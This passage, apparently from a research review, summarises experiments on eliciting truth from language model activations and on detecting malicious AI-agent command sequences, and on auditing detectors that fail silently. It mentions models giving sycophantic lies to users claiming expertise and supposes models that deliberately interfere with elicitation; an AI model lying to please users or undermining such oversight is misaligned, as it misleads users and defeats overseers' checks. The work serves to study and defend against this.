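In a third test, the model judged whether comments on news sites were sexually explicit. With every method except bootstrapping, its answers matched whether the comments were toxic about as closely as whether they were sexually explicit, or more closely. The PCA ensembles failed on this test but had succeeded on the political claims, where bootstrapping had failed. A developer who chose a method because it worked on one of these datasets would have chosen wrongly for the other.

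### Training sets with almost no bad examples

Subtracting group averages causes a further problem when most claims in the training set have the same truth value. Suppose truth contributes +1 to an activation when the completed statement is true and −1 when it is false, and a share s of the claims is correct. After subtraction, truth contributes 4(1 − s) to the difference for a correct claim and −4s for an incorrect one:

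| Share of claims correct | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Variance due to truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| 99% | 0.04 | −3.96 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0 | none | 0 |

When 99% of the claims are correct, truth produces only 4% as much variance as in a balanced set, so even a weak distraction can outweigh it. If all the claims are correct, subtraction removes truth completely.

Canavan and colleagues trained probes on GSM8K using either only correct or only wrong solutions, and measured how well they ranked a mixed test set in both cases. Training only on correct solutions made contrast-consistent search and PCA significantly worse, as expected. Training only on wrong solutions worked as well as balanced training, or slightly better, although by the argument above it should have been just as harmful. Canavan and colleagues call this result surprising. Possibly the model represents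 some wrong solutions as more plausible than others, so its activations still vary along the truth direction even though the labels are all the same.

The methods were less robust on computer commands. Each example was a sequence of ten commands from an AI agent doing a system administrator's task. In the malicious sequences, the agent also downloaded a harmless stand-in for malware and ran it at the tenth step. Canavan and colleagues trained on sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe.

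When 99% or 100% of the examples were safe, only easy-to-hard training had an AUROC above 0.75, reaching 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model. The balance of the command data cannot affect this method because it uses only the number comparisons. Easy labels helped the 8-billion-parameter model far less. Easy-to-hard training reached only 0.67 with that model, while contrast-consistent search could reach 0.75 when the training set was balanced.

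A detector with an AUROC of 0.87 is still far from practical. If the scores in each group are normally distributed with equal variance, a threshold that catches 80% of malicious sequences also flags about 23% of safe ones. Among 10,000 sequences with 100 malicious ones, reviewers would have to read about 2,200 false alarms to find 80 malicious sequences. At an AUROC of 0.75, they would have to read about 4,500.

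Results were weak even with balanced training data. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a blog post on the same experiments, attributes this to distractions such as answer length. The dataset also has a flaw that could have made detection look easier than it is. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but none in the malicious ones, so a method could identify some safe sequences by authorship.

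### Questions with no right answer

A calibrated model should be less sure about questions that it can't answer or that have no factual answer. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political value statements, such as the claim that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, incorrect solutions low scores, and political statements scores in between.

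They measured this by asking how much of the total variance in scores came from variation among the maths solutions:

relative confidence = ½ Var(maths) ÷ [½ Var(maths) + ½ Var(political) + ¼ (difference in means)²]

In each of these invented cases, the method ranks the maths solutions perfectly:

| Maths scores | Political scores | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|
| half +2, half −2 | all 0 | 1 |
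| half +2, half −2 | half +2, half −2 | 0.5 |
| half +2, half −2 | all +6 | 0.18 |

In the second case, the method is as sure about political values as about arithmetic. In the third, it mainly separates politics from maths.

With the 70-billion-parameter model, some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths solutions, but none of the label-free or easy-to-hard methods reached a relative confidence of 0.6. Contrast-consistent search mainly separated the two datasets. This is partly because the mixture was artificial, and real collections of questions rarely combine such different kinds of text. Bootstrapping's failure is more worrying, because it labelled all the politically liberal answers as correct, and fine-tuning on those labels would teach a model to present one side's values as facts.

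A probe trained on correct labels, with a target of 0.5 for the political statements, did well on this test. But it could have learned just to score political text near 0.5, so its success does not prove that the model represents which questions have answers.

### Combining probes and adding easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to combine many probes, in the hope that at least some would follow truth. Each ensemble used 128 or 256 probes, either random directions or the leading PCA directions. In the professor example above, the first PCA direction follows the professor and the second follows truth, so an ensemble of the leading PCA directions at least includes the one that follows truth.

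The ensemble still needs a way to decide how much each probe counts. One version uses no labels and adds the probes one at a time, reversing any probe that disagrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples. If most probes respond to the professor, this procedure will reinforce the professor's opinion. The other version uses the easy labels and gives each probe a weight proportional to

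e^[(AUROC on the easy task − 0.5) ÷ 0.1]

A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on number comparisons gets about 55 times the weight of one at 0.5. The labels are needed only to select among directions that PCA has already found in the hard data.

The other remedy was to train a single probe on a weighted sum of the contrast-consistent loss for the hard task and the ordinary supervised loss for the easy one. The supervised loss should keep the probe from learning a feature unrelated to truth.

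These remedies helped in some cases. The PCA ensembles were the only methods that followed factual correctness more than political leaning on LIAR, but they did not solve the problem with explicit comments. On the mix of maths and politics, the ensemble weighted by easy labels ranked the maths solutions worse than some other methods did. Canavan and colleagues also tried normalising separate clusters of activations, which earlier researchers had proposed as a remedy for distracting features. This made no appreciable difference when the distraction was the professor's opinion.

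Their tests left out fine-tuning, weak-to-strong training and richer consistency rules, and used bootstrapping as a substitute for internal coherence maximization that takes less compute. They also didn't test models that might deliberately interfere with attempts to elicit their knowledge. Such a model could make the problem much worse, since all these methods assume that it processes the test claims normally.

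### How far easy labels carry

Easy-to-hard training works only if it picks up truth from the easy examples, not another feature that matches truth on them. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, warns that a high probe score may reflect only information readily available in the input. For example, a probe trained on statements that one number is larger than another could learn whether the first number is bigger. It would then label "smaller than" statements backwards, because those are true when the first number is smaller.

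Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found a reversal of this kind with facts about cities. Probes trained on early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct almost perfectly separated true statements like "The city of Paris is in France" from false ones, but classified negated statements almost exactly backwards. In the middle layers, the probes classified both kinds of statement well.

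Another failure occurred when a probe trained on an easier task was tested on a harder one. Poulis and colleagues asked models whether exactly two of five listed cities were in a given country. A probe trained on this task had an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on a two-city version reached only 0.57. The activations therefore contained usable information about the answer that the probe trained on easier data did not pick up. These models had at most 9 billion parameters, so the result does not conflict with the success of easy labels on the 70-billion-parameter model.

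*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports more pessimistic results. Probes trained on one task mostly failed on others, and most pairs of probes pointed in nearly unrelated directions. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that such failures don't prove that models lack a general representation of truth. Their probes, each trained on one of five kinds of statement, from definitions to facts about fictional worlds, worked well on the other kinds.

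The same probes barely beat chance at detecting sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55 for Llama-3.3-70B. In these lies, the model gave its own answer to a science or maths question when asked neutrally, then changed it to match a user who claimed expertise. A single probe trained on all the kinds of data together, including the sycophantic lies, performed well on every kind. The model therefore has a general truth direction, but training on plain facts alone did not find it. Developers who want to detect insincerity probably need some labelled examples of it.

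Ying and colleagues also found that probes transferred better to sycophantic lies in pretrained models than in the chat models made from them. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the AUROC was 0.74 in the pretrained model and 0.62 in the chat model. Canavan and colleagues tested only pretrained models, so their results may overstate how well easy labels would work on the assistants people use.

Fine-tuning on easy examples has mixed results too. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, review earlier studies, one of which found that easy training data worked almost as well as hard data on hard questions. They suspected that those studies had relied too much on what people find difficult. They instead estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing:

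Pr(right) = 1 ÷ [1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)]

Question difficulty can be measured on the same scale as model ability, so that a model with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 1 and a 12% chance with one of difficulty 3. Kordi and colleagues divided six datasets into ten levels of difficulty and fine-tuned seven Qwen and Llama models on one level at a time. Fine-tuning helped most on nearby levels. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and accuracy sometimes fell below that of the model before fine-tuning. People's ratings of difficulty mostly had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models, so a developer may not know which examples are easy for a model. These experiments measured whether models learned to answer harder questions, which may be more demanding than training a probe to find knowledge a model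 already has.

### Failures that stay silent

Canavan and colleagues argue that the greatest danger is that nobody would notice such failures. Developers would use label-free methods where they have no labels, so they couldn't measure accuracy. A method that follows political leaning can still produce confident, consistent labels. Canavan and colleagues give the example of a system meant to detect AIs breaking the law in ways people would not notice. Its failures could remain hidden until one led to a catastrophe.

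Reviewers can detect some of these failures by checking a small sample of labels. Suppose a method has labelled 10,000 political claims, about half of them true, and reviewers check a random 20. If the method is right 90% of the time, it has a 99% chance of getting at least 15 of the 20 right. If it follows political leaning and is right half the time, the chance is only 2%, so 20 labels are enough to expose a method that does no better than guessing. Telling 80% accuracy from 90% takes about 130 labels, if the developer accepts a 5% risk of error in each direction.

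Reviewers can learn more from each label by checking claims on which two methods disagree. Suppose an easy-to-hard probe disagrees with the method on 3,000 claims. Each claim is either true or false, so exactly one of the two is right about each. If reviewers check ten of these claims at random and side with the probe on eight, the method is probably wrong on between 1,300 and 2,900 of the 3,000. This check can't find errors that both methods make, so reviewers should also check a random sample of all the claims.

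Checking how well a detector catches rare events takes more labels. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 command sequences are malicious, and a detector flags 500 sequences but catches only 20 of the attacks. The other 80 are among the 9,500 unflagged sequences. If reviewers check 100 of those at random, they have a 43% chance of finding no attacks. They would have to check about 350 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Overall accuracy is also uninformative, since a detector that flagged nothing would be right 99% of the time. Reviewers could instead plant 20 attacks and count how many the detector flags. This takes much less work, but planted attacks may be easier to spot than real ones.

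Reviewers can test a method on questions with no right answer without knowing any answers themselves. They can pick out a few dozen value judgments and check whether the method scores them as confidently as it scores facts. This check would have exposed how bootstrapping treated the liberal answers.

All these audits depend on reviewers who can judge the examples they check. If reviewers share a misconception with the model, they will mark its error as correct. When some claims are too hard for anyone to judge, reviewers can audit only the easier ones, and the developer has to assume that the method works equally well on the harder ones. Easy-to-hard training relies on the same assumption.
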